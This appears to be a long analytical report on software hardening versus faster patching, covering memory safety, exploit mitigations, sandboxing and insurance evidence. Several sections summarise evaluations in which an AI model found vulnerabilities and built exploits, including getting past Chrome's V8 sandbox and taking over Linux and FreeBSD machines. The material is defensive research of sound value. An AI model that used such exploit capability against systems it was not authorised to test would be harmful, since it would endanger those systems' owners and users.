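Web frameworks do something similar for cross-site scripting. Django, a toolkit for building websites, automatically converts special characters in a visitor's input so that the browser displays them as text. React, another toolkit, treats text and page markup as different kinds of content. Developers who use either get the safe behaviour without having to request it, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires.

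### Memory-safe languages

Much of the world's most important software is in C and C++, languages that let a program read or write almost any memory address it calculates. Two mistakes are especially common. In a buffer overflow, a program writes eleven items into a space meant for ten and overwrites whatever comes next. In a use-after-free, a program releases a block of memory but keeps a pointer, which stores the block's address, and uses it after the block holds something else. An attacker who controls the data involved may be able to change values that the program relies on.

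Memory-safe languages prevent ordinary code from reading past the end of a list or using memory after its release. If a Rust program tries to read the eleventh item of a ten-item list, a check stops the program. The Rust compiler also tracks which part of the program owns each block of memory, and won't compile code that could use a block after its release.

Google has the longest public record of what happens when a large project adopts such a language. Google (2024) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76 per cent of vulnerabilities in its Android operating system in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025), who works on Android at Google, reports in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025. His figure covers Google's own and third-party open-source code in the Android platform, written in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust. He published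 it about two months before the end of the year but expected little change.

The number of memory-safety flaws fell along with their share, so the share did not fall only because other kinds of flaw became more common. By September 2024, Google had counted 27 memory-safety flaws that year and projected 36 for the full year.

Android's developers achieved this mostly by writing new code in Rust rather than rewriting old code. According to the project's undated documentation, over 70 per cent of the platform's code is memory-unsafe, and rewriting it all is infeasible. In the first three quarters of 2025, Google's own Android code grew slightly more in Rust than in C++. Google found that the share of flaws involving memory safety closely follows the language used for new code, which suggests that recent changes produce far more than their share of the flaws people find.

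Vander Stoep also reports that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, while the team had found one in roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. One flaw is a small sample, but even four or five undiscovered others would raise the density to only about one per million. The more serious problem with the comparison is that the Rust code is newer, so researchers have had much less time to search it.

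The one flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a component that handles images, and Google fixed it before any public release. It was in a block of code marked "unsafe", where Rust allows direct handling of memory. Operating systems need some unsafe code to work with hardware and older C code. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust, or around 200,000 lines, is in such blocks, and it would contain some 200 flaws if they were as common there as in Android's C and C++. The CrabbyAVIF flaw could not be exploited, because Android's memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large blocks of memory with pages that programs are forbidden to access, and a program that tries to access one crashes.

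Unsafe code remains a risk elsewhere. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of the model that found the OpenBSD bug. The flaw was in the unsafe code of a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. Cloud companies use such monitors to keep customers' systems apart. The flaw let one customer's system write into the monitor's memory, although Mythos Preview couldn't turn it into a working exploit.

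Rust hasn't slowed Android's developers down. Vander Stoep found that reviewers spent about 25 per cent less time on Rust changes than on C++ changes of similar size, and that developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many developers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer. But teams choose which components to write in Rust, so differences between the components may explain part of the gap.

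### Adding checks to old C++

Developers can protect C++ code that nobody will rewrite by replacing the standard library it uses. Most C++ programs keep lists and text in containers from this library, and the ordinary version often doesn't check whether an item exists before fetching it. Google (2024) describes a hardened version of libc++, one of the library's main implementations, that checks every access to an item in a `std::vector`, the most common kind of list. Once developers recompile a program with hardening turned on, an access outside the list stops the program instead of silently reading or damaging other data.

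Google applied hardened libc++ to hundreds of millions of lines of code. *C++26* (Dargo, 2026), citing the proposal to standardise the feature, reports that this slowed programs by 0.30 per cent on average and exposed over 1,000 bugs, some of them security-critical. At that rate, a company with a thousand busy servers would need about three more. Keeping the slowdown this low depends partly on choosing which checks to run. LLVM, the project that maintains libc++, recommends that most projects use its "fast" mode, which includes only the security-critical checks that take little time.

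Some teams run such checks only during testing, but testers rarely send the inputs an attacker would. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) describes the rollout at Google, which worked with Apple on the code, and the benefits of leaving the checks on in the software customers use.

C++26, the 2026 version of the language, makes these checks part of the standard. The three main libraries already had hardened modes, but each worked differently. Sutter, a long-time leader of the C++ standards committee, says the new standard covers dozens of the most widely used operations. It doesn't cover code that calculates addresses itself, and it isn't a general solution to use-after-free flaws. The flaws it misses stay in the program, so defenders have to make them hard to exploit.

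### Denying the attacker the next step

Suppose a buffer overflow in a server program lets an attacker overwrite part of its memory. The attacker's simplest next step is to send machine instructions disguised as data and make the program run them. Non-executable memory prevents this. The operating system lets a program write to a page of memory or run instructions from it, but never both, a rule known as W^X, for "write or execute". The attacker's instructions arrive in writable memory, so the processor will not run them.

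The program's own instructions can still run, so an attacker may try to misuse them, but must first know where they are. Address randomisation moves the program and its libraries to different places in memory each time the program starts, and KASLR does the same for the kernel each time the machine boots. Carlini and colleagues explain that an attacker who can write to kernel memory but not read it can then change something without knowing what. The protection lasts only while the locations stay secret.

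An attacker also has to redirect the program. Programs constantly jump to addresses stored in memory, for example when a function finishes and returns to the code that called it. An attacker who overwrites one of those addresses chooses where the program goes next. Control-flow integrity checks, before a jump, that the destination is one the program could legitimately use. Apple has built a form of this into its chips since 2018. The processor adds a short cryptographic signature to a stored address and verifies it before jumping, and an address written by an attacker lacks a valid signature. Control-flow integrity doesn't protect ordinary data, such as a field that records whether a user is an administrator.

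These features help only where developers have turned them on. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old buffer overflow in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, another operating system, and built an exploit that gave complete control of the machine. FreeBSD's developers had compiled the kernel with the weaker form of overflow detection, which covers only functions with character buffers. This buffer held integers, so the compiler left it unprotected, and an audit that checked only whether overflow detection was on would have missed the gap. FreeBSD also didn't randomise the kernel's location.

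The Linux kernel did better against attacks over a network. Mythos Preview found many memory flaws there that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it hadn't exploited any of them, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defences. The model did succeed several times when it started from an ordinary account on the machine. These results come from Anthropic's tests of a single model in early 2026, and its failure is weak evidence that a later model will fail too.

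### Memory tagging

Memory tagging can stop an attacker from corrupting memory, whereas non-executable memory and control-flow integrity take effect after the corruption. Arm, whose processor designs are in nearly all phones, published its Memory Tagging Extension in 2019. The allocator, the software that hands out memory, gives each block a small number called a tag and puts the same tag in the pointer to the block. The processor compares the two tags whenever the program uses the pointer.

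Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes how this catches both common mistakes. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so a write that runs past the end of one block doesn't match the tag of the next, and the processor stops it. When the program releases a block, the allocator gives it a new tag before reusing it, so the old pointer no longer works. In either case, the operating system can end the program and record what happened.

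Apple considered Arm's original design too weak to stop attacks. In one mode the processor reported a mismatch late, which gave the attacker time to act, and in every mode it did not check memory without tags. Apple worked with Arm on a revised specification, released in 2022, and built Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on it. On the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, MIE protects the kernel and over 70 other system processes.

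MIE combines tags with allocators that keep different types of object on separate pages of memory. Many attacks depend on putting one type of object where the program expects another, and separate pages make that difficult. A page on an iPhone is 16 kilobytes, so separate pages can't keep small objects of similar types apart. Apple uses tags for those, which limits the number of checks the processor has to make.

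Memory tagging takes up chip area, slows the processor and uses memory. Apple says the effect on performance is minimal but gives no figures for any of these. Arm's design uses a four-bit tag for every 16 bytes, so the tags alone take up space equal to about 3 per cent of the memory they protect.

To test MIE, Apple's attack specialists tried to rebuild exploits that had worked against earlier iPhones, mostly from companies that sell spyware to governments. These exploits are chains of several steps, each of which depends on a flaw. The specialists couldn't restore any of the chains on a phone with MIE, even by substituting new flaws. They also tried the recent vulnerabilities they thought most likely to survive, and found only unreliable effects. MIE doesn't catch overflows inside a single block, where everything has the same tag. Apple says these are extremely rare.

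Apple evaluated MIE itself, although its specialists had attacked the design for five years and had good reason to find problems before spyware companies did. Outside evidence is less favourable. Calif, a security firm, reports that its researchers, working with Mythos Preview, built a working exploit against the kernel of a Mac with MIE turned on within a week of finding the flaws. Calif withheld the details until Apple could fix the flaws. The exploit means that memory corruption on these machines can't be considered solved, though a single success by experts doesn't refute Apple's claim that MIE makes attacks much more expensive.

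According to Provos, the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi argues that new hardware with memory tagging may protect old code before anyone rewrites it, because people replace their phones every few years and rewriting the world's C and C++ will take considerably longer. CHERI, a research design, goes further by making each pointer carry the limits of the memory it may use and having the processor enforce those limits.

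### Confining the damage

Privilege separation divides a program into processes and gives each one only the access it needs. The riskiest process runs in a sandbox, a set of restrictions that keeps it away from files, devices and other programs. Browsers rely heavily on this because they run code from strangers whenever someone opens a web page.

Firefox displays web pages in sandboxed content processes, separated by site. A privileged parent process does the work that needs wider access, and content processes request that work by sending it messages. An attacker who exploits a flaw in Firefox's JavaScript engine therefore controls only the process for one site. To get further, the attacker needs another flaw, either in the parent process or in the operating system.

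Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that for this reason a single flaw, even one rated high or critical, usually isn't enough to compromise the browser. The model found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of them high. Mozilla bases that rating on how the program crashes and generally doesn't build an exploit to check, so a high rating doesn't mean that a flaw can be used by itself to take over a computer.

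The separation works only if the parent process treats every message as potentially hostile. Mozilla's developers failed to ensure this for wallpaper images. A content process could send the parent any image, and the parent would decode it. An attacker exploiting a flaw in the image decoder would normally have been confined to the sandbox, but here would have gained the parent's privileges. Mozilla's AI-assisted search found this and several other possible ways out of the sandbox by letting the model assume that it already controlled a content process.

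Mozilla also saw an earlier piece of hardening work. In JavaScript, objects share properties through a common object called a prototype. Security researchers had reported several ways to escape the sandbox by altering prototypes in the parent process. Mozilla froze these prototypes by default instead of fixing each report separately. Its staff later read the logs of the AI search and found many attempts at this kind of escape, which the frozen prototypes had blocked. Mozilla doesn't give the number of attempts, but this is a fairer test than most because the hardening was already in place and the model had no information that this route was closed.

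Splitting a program into separate processes uses more memory, and messages between the processes take time. Developers also have to decide which side of the boundary each new feature belongs on. The split is much easier to make in a new program than in one whose parts have shared data for twenty years.

### Added labour and closed routes

Freezing prototypes closes a route of attack, so an attacker gains nothing by continuing to try it. Other protections only make an attack longer and more tedious. This difference mattered less when exploits came from a small number of expensive specialists, because a few extra weeks of work could make most targets not worth attacking.

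Carlini and colleagues expect AI models run at large scale to get through the tedious steps of an attack quickly. They warn that protections whose value comes mainly from "friction" may become "considerably weaker" against attackers who use AI. They expect hard barriers, such as W^X and KASLR, to remain useful.

Tests by Carlini and colleagues give some idea of how cheap it has become to write exploits. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel, and it picked out 40 that looked exploitable. It then built working exploits for more than half of those 40, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. But the two that Anthropic published both need a network-administration permission that most hardened machines don't give to ordinary users, so they fail on those machines.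 Carlini and colleagues say they have others of similar complexity that don't need the permission.

KASLR is a strange example of a hard barrier because it depends on a secret. Carlini and colleagues describe nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four flaws to take over a Linux machine, and in at least one of them it used a flaw to get past KASLR. KASLR may well stop an attacker who has only one flaw, but an attacker who has plenty only needs to find one more. W^X is a better example because it has no secret to discover.

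Whether a protection blocks a route of attack can therefore depend on how many other flaws the program contains. Vander Stoep similarly argues that having fewer memory flaws in Android makes its other defences more effective, because attackers have fewer flaws to chain together. This is a good reason to combine a safer language with exploit mitigations instead of choosing between them.

Memory tagging is harder to classify. A write into the neighbouring block always fails, because Apple's allocator gives neighbouring blocks different tags. For other errors, a random match is possible, because a four-bit tag has only 16 possible values. But a wrong guess crashes the program and leaves a record, which makes guessing far less attractive to an attacker.

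Designers can also be wrong about whether a protection blocks attackers or only makes more work for them. Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, has a sandbox around the memory that holds a page's objects, meant to keep a flaw in the engine from spreading further. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, a test in which AI models receive a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch for the flaw, then try to write an exploit. In May 2026 the sandbox stopped most of the models, but the strongest, Mythos Preview, got past it in over half of the 41 cases, and in 21 it went on to run code of its choice. Even then, it would have controlled only something like a single browser tab, because the browser's main sandbox would still have been around it.

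### Errors that remain

None of these methods tells a program who should be allowed to do what. Suppose the retailer's website shows an order when a customer enters its number:

```
SQLExecute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?", Array(id))
```

The query passes Gaynor's check, and the program could be written in Rust and run in a sandbox, but if the developer forgot to confirm that the order belongs to the person asking, anyone can still read other people's orders by changing the order number. Developers can make this mistake less likely by requiring every lookup to go through a function that also takes the customer's identity. Someone still has to decide what each customer may see, and staff in the returns department will need a different rule.

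Such logic errors also occur in code that specialists have examined closely. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a critical flaw in a widely used cryptography library that let an attacker bypass certificate checks. Computers use certificates to prove their identity to each other. The usual automatic tools have trouble detecting logic errors because the program never does anything obviously forbidden, like reading outside its memory.

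According to Gaynor, six of the ten most common causes, including the top three, of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited in 2025 are open to systemic fixes. This is a personal judgment, and Gaynor doesn't say which six. The remaining four would still need other defences.

These defenses also don't prevent crashes. A failed bounds check or a mismatched tag usually ends the program, which is much better than letting an attacker take it over, but an attacker who only wanted to shut the service down still succeeds. Provos's OpenBSD bug only crashed the machine, so stopping safely at the error would have made little difference to its victims.

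Older devices lack some of these protections. Earlier iPhones get Apple's safer allocators but can't check tags, because their chips don't have the necessary circuits. Firmware, the software built into a device's components, often has high privileges and can't use many of the usual mitigations, so Google has been moving some of its firmware to Rust.

Formal verification offers the strongest assurance. Developers write a mathematical specification of what a program should do and then prove, with software that checks each step, that the code does it for every input, whereas testing covers only some inputs. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers completed such a proof in 2009. It has roughly 10,000 lines of code, small enough for the complete analysis that Anderson's reference monitor required. The same method is far from practical for programs the size of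 a browser, because the labour grows so quickly with size.

A proof also covers only the properties in the specification, and it relies on assumptions about everything else, such as the processor working as documented. The retailer could prove that its login page admits nobody without the right password. If the specification omits the page for resetting a forgotten password, an attacker who can reset other people's passwords can still log in, even though the proof is correct.

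## Does hardening prevent more harm than faster patching?

Companies that harden their systems have fewer security incidents, and so do companies that patch quickly. It's hard to tell which practice prevents more harm, because careful companies tend to do both. The evidence is mostly insurance claims, reports on past breaches, and one engineer's analysis of about 70 break-ins.

### Evidence from insurance claims

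In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan (2023) compared companies' answers to a long security questionnaire with the incidents they later had, using US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, it divided the incident rate among companies that answered no by the rate among companies that answered yes. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the measure had incidents twice as often.

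| Measure | Ratio | Companies answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Software enforces the chosen settings and reapplies them | 5.58 | 96% |
| A dedicated tool manages administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Target of seven days for patching high-severity flaws | 2.19 | 24% |
| Target of seven days for patching critical flaws | 1.57 | 53% |

The first row is the hardening question, which had the highest ratio in the study. Marsh McLennan announced that companies with automated hardening were "nearly six times less likely" to have an incident. Supporters of hardening can reasonably cite this figure, but it is weaker evidence than it looks.

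Only 4 per cent of companies answered no to the hardening question. If the study had 500 companies, its overall incident rate of 9.6 per cent would mean that 48 had an incident. For the rate among companies that didn't harden to be about 5.58 times the rate among those that did, 9 of the 20 that didn't harden and 39 of the 480 that did would have had incidents. If four of those nine had been luckier, the ratio would have been about 3. A larger sample would be less sensitive to luck, but the comparison would still depend on a small and unusual group, because a company with no central control over its settings in 2021 probably lacked many other security measures too.

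An oddity in the patching figures suggests the same thing. Patching critical flaws quickly has a lower ratio than patching high-severity flaws quickly, although critical flaws are worse and fixing them should help at least as much. The most likely explanation is that few companies aim to patch high-severity flaws within a week, and those that do are careful about everything. Multi-factor authentication for administrators had a ratio of 0.85, so companies that required it had slightly more incidents. The extra login step is unlikely to have caused them. Larger companies, or ones that had already been attacked, may have been more likely to require it.

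The answers are also uncertain. Companies described their own security to a broker that arranges their insurance. The patching questions were about targets, which a company can miss, and the hardening question was about whether software enforces the settings, not whether they are strict.

Even at face value, the ratios don't justify putting hardening first everywhere, because faster patching could prevent more incidents overall when few companies do it. In the example with 500 companies, if the 20 that hadn't hardened did so and their incident rate fell to that of the others, total incidents would drop from 48 to about 41. Only 120 companies would have the seven-day target for high-severity flaws, and if the other 380 adopted it with the same success, the total would drop to about 25. This calculation assumes that the correlations are causal, which they probably aren't, but using the 5.58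 ratio to set priorities requires the same assumption.

Marsh McLennan's later report, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), gives another reason for caution. The broker reported that companies that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13 per cent less likely to have a breach-related claim. Although rehearsals don't keep intruders out, they may stop a small incident from growing into a claim, or the companies that hold them may be better run in general.

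Other researchers have looked for measures that do well in several studies. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), Daniel Woods and Sezaneh Seymour reviewed 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from universities, and ranked attack surface management first and speed of patching second. Woods and Seymour both work for Coalition, which sells cyber insurance, and one of the 18 studies is Coalition's own.

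The review's first-place ranking overstates the case for hardening. The ranking rests partly on the Marsh McLennan figure of 5.58, so the review doesn't independently confirm that figure. The top-ranked category also includes organisation size, which hardening can't change. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains each company managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 per cent. A study that followed Fortune 500 companies over time provides better support for hardening, because it found that companies with more open ports showed more signs of compromise.

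The evidence for patching is in some ways better, because much of it comes from scans of companies' internet-facing machines and doesn't depend on the companies' own accounts. Intelligent Insurer describes a comparison of thousands of organisations that had suffered incidents with others that hadn't, which found that patching speed was correlated with incidents. BitSight, which did the scanning, sells security ratings. Scans also miss everything inside the network, including most of the restrictions on the retailer's shop server.

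In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, Woods and Seymour also report Coalition's finding that customers running software no longer supported by its vendor were 3.69 times as likely to file a claim. They count this under patching because nobody issues patches for such software. But the owner has to remove or replace it, and removal is a hardening measure. Counting the result under hardening instead would make hardening look better, even though the evidence would be the same.

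### How breaches begin

Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, publishes an annual study of breaches, the Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. In that edition, 31 per cent of breaches began with an exploited flaw, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Stolen credentials had been the most common starting point in every earlier edition, over almost two decades. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that exploited flaws rose from 20 per cent the year before, while credential abuse fell from 22 per cent to 13.

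Patching got slower over the same period. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. These should be the easiest for a company to prioritise, yet organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of them, down from 38 per cent. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports from the same data that the median organisation faced roughly 50 per cent more critical flaws than a year earlier.

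All of this happened before the AI models of 2026, so they can't have caused it. Companies were already falling behind when flaws were still comparatively hard to find.

The 31 per cent figure covers only how attackers got in, so it can't be used to work out which defences would have stopped them. Log4j attacks, for example, would count as exploited flaws, but either a patch or egress control could have interrupted most of them. Comparing the defences requires going through individual breaches and asking which measures would have made a difference.

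### Provos's estimate of 65 per cent

In APNIC's *Three security invariants could prevent 65% of breaches* (2025), Provos examines about 70 breaches, including SolarWinds and the 2015 theft of personnel records from the US government. Software he wrote collected public accounts of each breach and used AI models to analyse its technical cause. He then chose controls to evaluate and asked AI models which of them could have prevented each breach. For over 65 per cent of the breaches, the models picked at least one of hardware keys, egress control or allowlisting.

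One of his examples is the 2024 breach at National Public Data, a company that collected personal records. Passwords had leaked in plain text, but they would have been useless on their own if logging in had also required a hardware key.

The models' judgements that a control *could* have prevented a breach rest on two assumptions rather than on measurement. The first is that the company had installed the control on every system, and the second is that the attackers wouldn't have tried something else. Provos recognises the second problem in another context, writing that a house with nine of its ten doors locked isn't 90 per cent secure, because a burglar will use the tenth. In his 2026 essay, he says the controls would have "impeded" the breaches, which is easier to defend than "prevented".

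The breaches are also limited to those that became public, and Provos found that very few of the reports describe the victim's internal network in any detail. He had hoped to evaluate more controls, such as limits on which customer records staff can open, but had to stop because the reports lacked this detail. He asked whether insurers had better analyses but couldn't easily get any. It's surprising that he trusts the same reports enough to judge egress control, since that judgment also depends on how the victim's network was arranged.

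More importantly, Provos didn't test patching. If he had asked the models which breaches a patch within seven days could have prevented, the answer might have been 20 per cent or 50 per cent of them. Patching would not have helped with SolarWinds, where the attackers hid their code in an official update. Without a figure for patching, the 65 per cent supports adopting the three controls but doesn't show that they prevent more harm than faster patching.

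### Open flaws and repair time

A simple model helps to explain why the rate of discovery matters so much. The average number of open flaws, meaning flaws that people have found but the organisation hasn't yet repaired, equals the rate at which new ones arrive multiplied by the average time each stays open:

```
open flaws = flaws found per month × months to repair each one
```

Suppose an organisation learns of 40 flaws a month and takes 15 days, or half a month, to repair each. It will have 40 × 0.5 = 20 open flaws on an average day. If it learns of 200 a month and repair still takes 15 days, it will have 100. To get back to 20, it must cut repair time to a tenth of a month, or three days.

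Harm depends on how much damage each open flaw allows as well as on how many there are:

```
expected harm = open flaws × expected harm per open flaw
```

Hardening reduces the harm from each open flaw. If an organisation has 100 open flaws and hardening cuts the harm from each by 80 per cent, it is as well off as an organisation with 20 open flaws and no hardening. In this example, hardening that blocks four attacks in five achieves as much as patching every flaw five times faster.

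The formula works only while the organisation keeps up with new flaws. If its staff can repair 100 flaws a month and 200 arrive, the backlog grows by 100 every month and never settles at an average. Hiring another engineer then helps much more than the formula implies, and so does ignoring flaws that don't matter. Woods and Seymour cite an estimate that attackers use only about 5 per cent of published flaws. A security team that could identify those flaws could let the rest wait, although that share may rise if exploits become cheaper to write.

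The model also leaves out flaws that only attackers have found, which hardening can make less harmful but nobody can patch yet.

When attackers exploit flaws sooner, both faster patching and hardening become more valuable. If attackers need ten days to write an exploit after a flaw becomes public, an organisation that patches in 15 days is exposed for five days, and one that patches in three isn't exposed at all. If attackers need only nine hours, the first organisation is exposed for more than 14 days and the second for more than two and a half. Cutting the repair time from 15 days to three then saves 12 days of exposure instead of five, but the system still needs other protection, such as hardening, until the patch is installed.

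### Why layers can't simply be multiplied

If three controls each stop 90 per cent of attacks and fail independently, as the Ware report recommended for fallback safeguards, together they let through one attack in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). In most companies, the controls don't fail independently. One administrator account may control the retailer's firewall, allowlist and login system, so an attacker who steals it can switch off all three. If this happens in one attack in 50, then out of 1,000 attacks, 20 succeed through the stolen account and about one of the other 980 gets past the three controls in the ordinary way, for a total of about 21 instead of one. Adding a fourth control under the same account would hardly reduce that total, because almost all the successful attacks come through the account. The retailer would gain more by giving the firewall a separate administrator with a separate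 hardware key.

Marsh McLennan warns readers against making the same error with its ratios. Its analysts examined each measure separately, and companies that have one measure often have the others, so each ratio already includes some of the benefit of the rest. Multiplying the ratios for enforced settings, administrator rights and high-severity patching gives about 36, but this doesn't mean that a company with all three would have one thirty-sixth as many incidents.

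The 90 per cent figure is an average over the attacks tried so far. Once most targets have a control, attackers concentrate on methods that avoid it, so it stops a smaller share of attacks.

### What AI-driven discovery changed in 2026

Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. IT Brew (2026) quotes the company's claim that the model had already found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities". Anthropic gave selected companies early access, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first, and did not release the model to the public.

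According to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox vulnerabilities in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of them, nearly two thirds. In the simple model, if discovery rises twentyfold, repair has to become twenty times faster to keep the number of open flaws constant.

One such month doesn't establish a new permanent rate, though. Many of the Firefox flaws had been in the code for years, and a new method finds the backlog first. Gaynor describes the same pattern when coverage-guided fuzzing matured. This technique feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code, and for a time it found flaws in nearly everything people tried it on. Discovery may slow down once the old flaws are gone, unless each new generation of models can find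 flaws that the last one missed.

In July, Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities, a record at the time, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*. Microsoft combines these fixes into a few large updates, so a company that uses its products doesn't have to install each one separately. Firefox users likewise got Mozilla's fixes by updating their browser. The number of flaws an update fixes affects how dangerous it is to wait, but the administrator's work depends more on how many updates there are and how often one breaks something.

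Attackers have become faster too. Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream told Axios that his team had seen an attacker build a working exploit for a critical flaw within nine hours of its disclosure and use it against government customers. This is a single case from a company that sells security, so it is weak evidence about the typical attack. IT Brew cites research by Palo Alto Networks, another security company, which found that some attackers began scanning for vulnerable machines within 15 minutes of a flaw's announcement. Scanning only finds targets, and the attacker still needs an exploit, but AI models can now write many exploits, often by studying what the patch changes.

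Getting a fix to users now takes longer than finding the flaw and writing the fix. An article for the RSA Conference, an industry event, describes two cases from 2026 in which researchers using AI took a week or less to find exploitable flaws in programs they didn't know. The maintainers confirmed the reports and began correcting the source code within a day, but the corrections took months to reach users. One of the programs was DCMTK, a free toolkit that manufacturers build into medical imaging systems, and one of its flaws let a stranger read patients' appointment records. Hospitals can't install the corrected toolkit themselves, so they have to wait for the manufacturer of each scanner to adopt the fix, test it and send out an update.

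Volunteers who maintain free software have also struggled with the large number of reports. The developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, have closed their reward programme for reporting flaws, according to the Center for Internet Security.

### Architecture before speed

As part of Project Glasswing, Cloudflare tested the model Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. In Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its security chief, Grant Bourzikas, says several teams at other companies reacted to the model by setting a two-hour limit between the announcement of a flaw and a patch on their live systems. He thinks this is a mistake. If a company's regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything that used to work, take a day, it can meet the limit only by skipping them, and the bugs it then ships tend to be worse than the one it was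 fixing. Cloudflare also let the model write some patches, and a few fixed the original flaw but quietly broke something else.

Bourzikas would rather make the gap between disclosure and patch matter less. He wants defences in front of an application that stop attacks from reaching the flaw, and a design in which a flaw in one part gives no access to the others. He also wants companies to be able to install a fix everywhere at the same time. That is a way of patching faster, so his position is less opposed to speed than it first appears.

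Cloudflare sells defences that sit in front of applications, and Bourzikas writes that its products apply these principles for customers. In a follow-up, Cloudflare explains the architecture by describing how it uses those products itself. This commercial interest is a better reason to doubt that customers should buy the particular filters Cloudflare recommends than to doubt the point about regression tests, which any engineer can check against their own release process.

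Provos goes further and writes that there is "no winning this race on patch cadence". Anyone can find more flaws by paying for more use of an AI model, and he estimates that auditing one program costs between tens and low hundreds of dollars. He found his own OpenBSD bug again with several models, including GLM 5.1, whose weights anyone can download, so restricting access to the best models won't keep this ability from attackers. Organisations can't speed up patching in the same way, because each one has to test and deploy patches on its own systems.

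Provos's case for hardening is more convincing for old hospital scanners than for web browsers. Patching can speed up a great deal where the developer controls delivery, as Mozilla did when it could send out its April fixes through automatic updates. Provos also has a stake in hardening, since he promotes his controls through a website and is developing a game about them for executives.

Hardening is also slow to install. Provos admits that adding egress control at an existing company is risky and takes a long time, because some programs contact an outside service only once a month and nobody remembers the connection until it fails. A company that starts such a project today will go through many more patch cycles before it protects anything.

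Gaynor thinks developers overwhelmed by reports should accept slightly slower fixes for individual flaws in order to remove their common cause, as in the SQL case, even though they will want to fix the flaws one at a time. Gaynor sees searching finished code for flaws mainly as a way to discover what is wrong with a team's tools, so a team that only fixes the flaws it finds wastes most of the search's value. Gaynor answers the objection that an overwhelmed team has no time for large changes by recommending small steps that each bring some benefit.

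The answer depends on how dangerous the unpatched flaws are. If attackers are already using one, a team can't leave it unpatched for a week while rewriting its database functions. Gaynor's employer, Anthropic, sells models that can find flaws and help rewrite code, although the advice to remove whole classes of flaws is much older than those models.

### Why most teams still have to patch faster

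Heather Adkins, a senior security executive at Google, replies that most teams must still patch faster. Cloudflare's warning about a two-hour limit doesn't contradict her advice for a company that takes 43 days to patch, the median Verizon reports. Even if its regression tests take a full day, such a company could patch six weeks sooner without skipping any of them. The delay probably comes from approvals, maintenance schedules and machines missing from its inventory, and shortening it doesn't require a new architecture.

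Most organisations also run software that other people wrote. They can't move it to Rust or rewrite its database queries, so only their suppliers can apply Gaynor's remedy. They can restrict what the software can access, but the restrictions sometimes fail, as the standard ones did with Copy Fail. When that happens, their safety depends on how quickly they can install the patch.

In a joint statement of 15 May 2026, quoted in Phoenix Security's *Vulnerapocalypse*, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury similarly called on regulated firms to repair vulnerabilities "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale". Phoenix Security sells vulnerability management software, so it benefits when companies put patching first, just as Cloudflare benefits when companies put architecture first.

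Much of the disagreement arises because each side has different organisations in mind. Cloudflare runs its own code on its own machines and can deploy a fix in hours, so it would gain little from patching an hour faster. A local authority with two administrators and a three-month patching backlog could reduce its risk considerably by turning on automatic updates for staff laptops, which takes far less work than dividing its network. If the authority also has an old payroll server that staff are afraid to update, a firewall rule may be the only realistic way to protect it.

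### Outspending the attacker

In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Drew Breunig (2026), who writes about AI, expects security to become a matter of money. The article starts from a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave several models a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. One of the models, Mythos Preview, completed it in three of ten attempts. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and cost about $12,500. Including the failed attempts, a complete takeover cost roughly $42,000 on average. The models were still making progress when the budget ran out.

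Breunig concludes that defenders must spend more tokens on finding exploits than attackers will spend on using them. He compares this to Bitcoin's "proof of work", in which success depends on how much computation is done. He expects developers to end each project with a stage in which AI models search for exploits until the budget runs out. Breunig calls this stage "hardening", but it is mostly a search for flaws to patch, not hardening in the narrow sense.

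He concludes that shared open-source software will become more valuable. A thousand companies that rely on the same library can share the cost of searching it for flaws, while a company that writes its own replacement has to pay for the whole search. He acknowledges that a popular library is also a more rewarding target for attackers.

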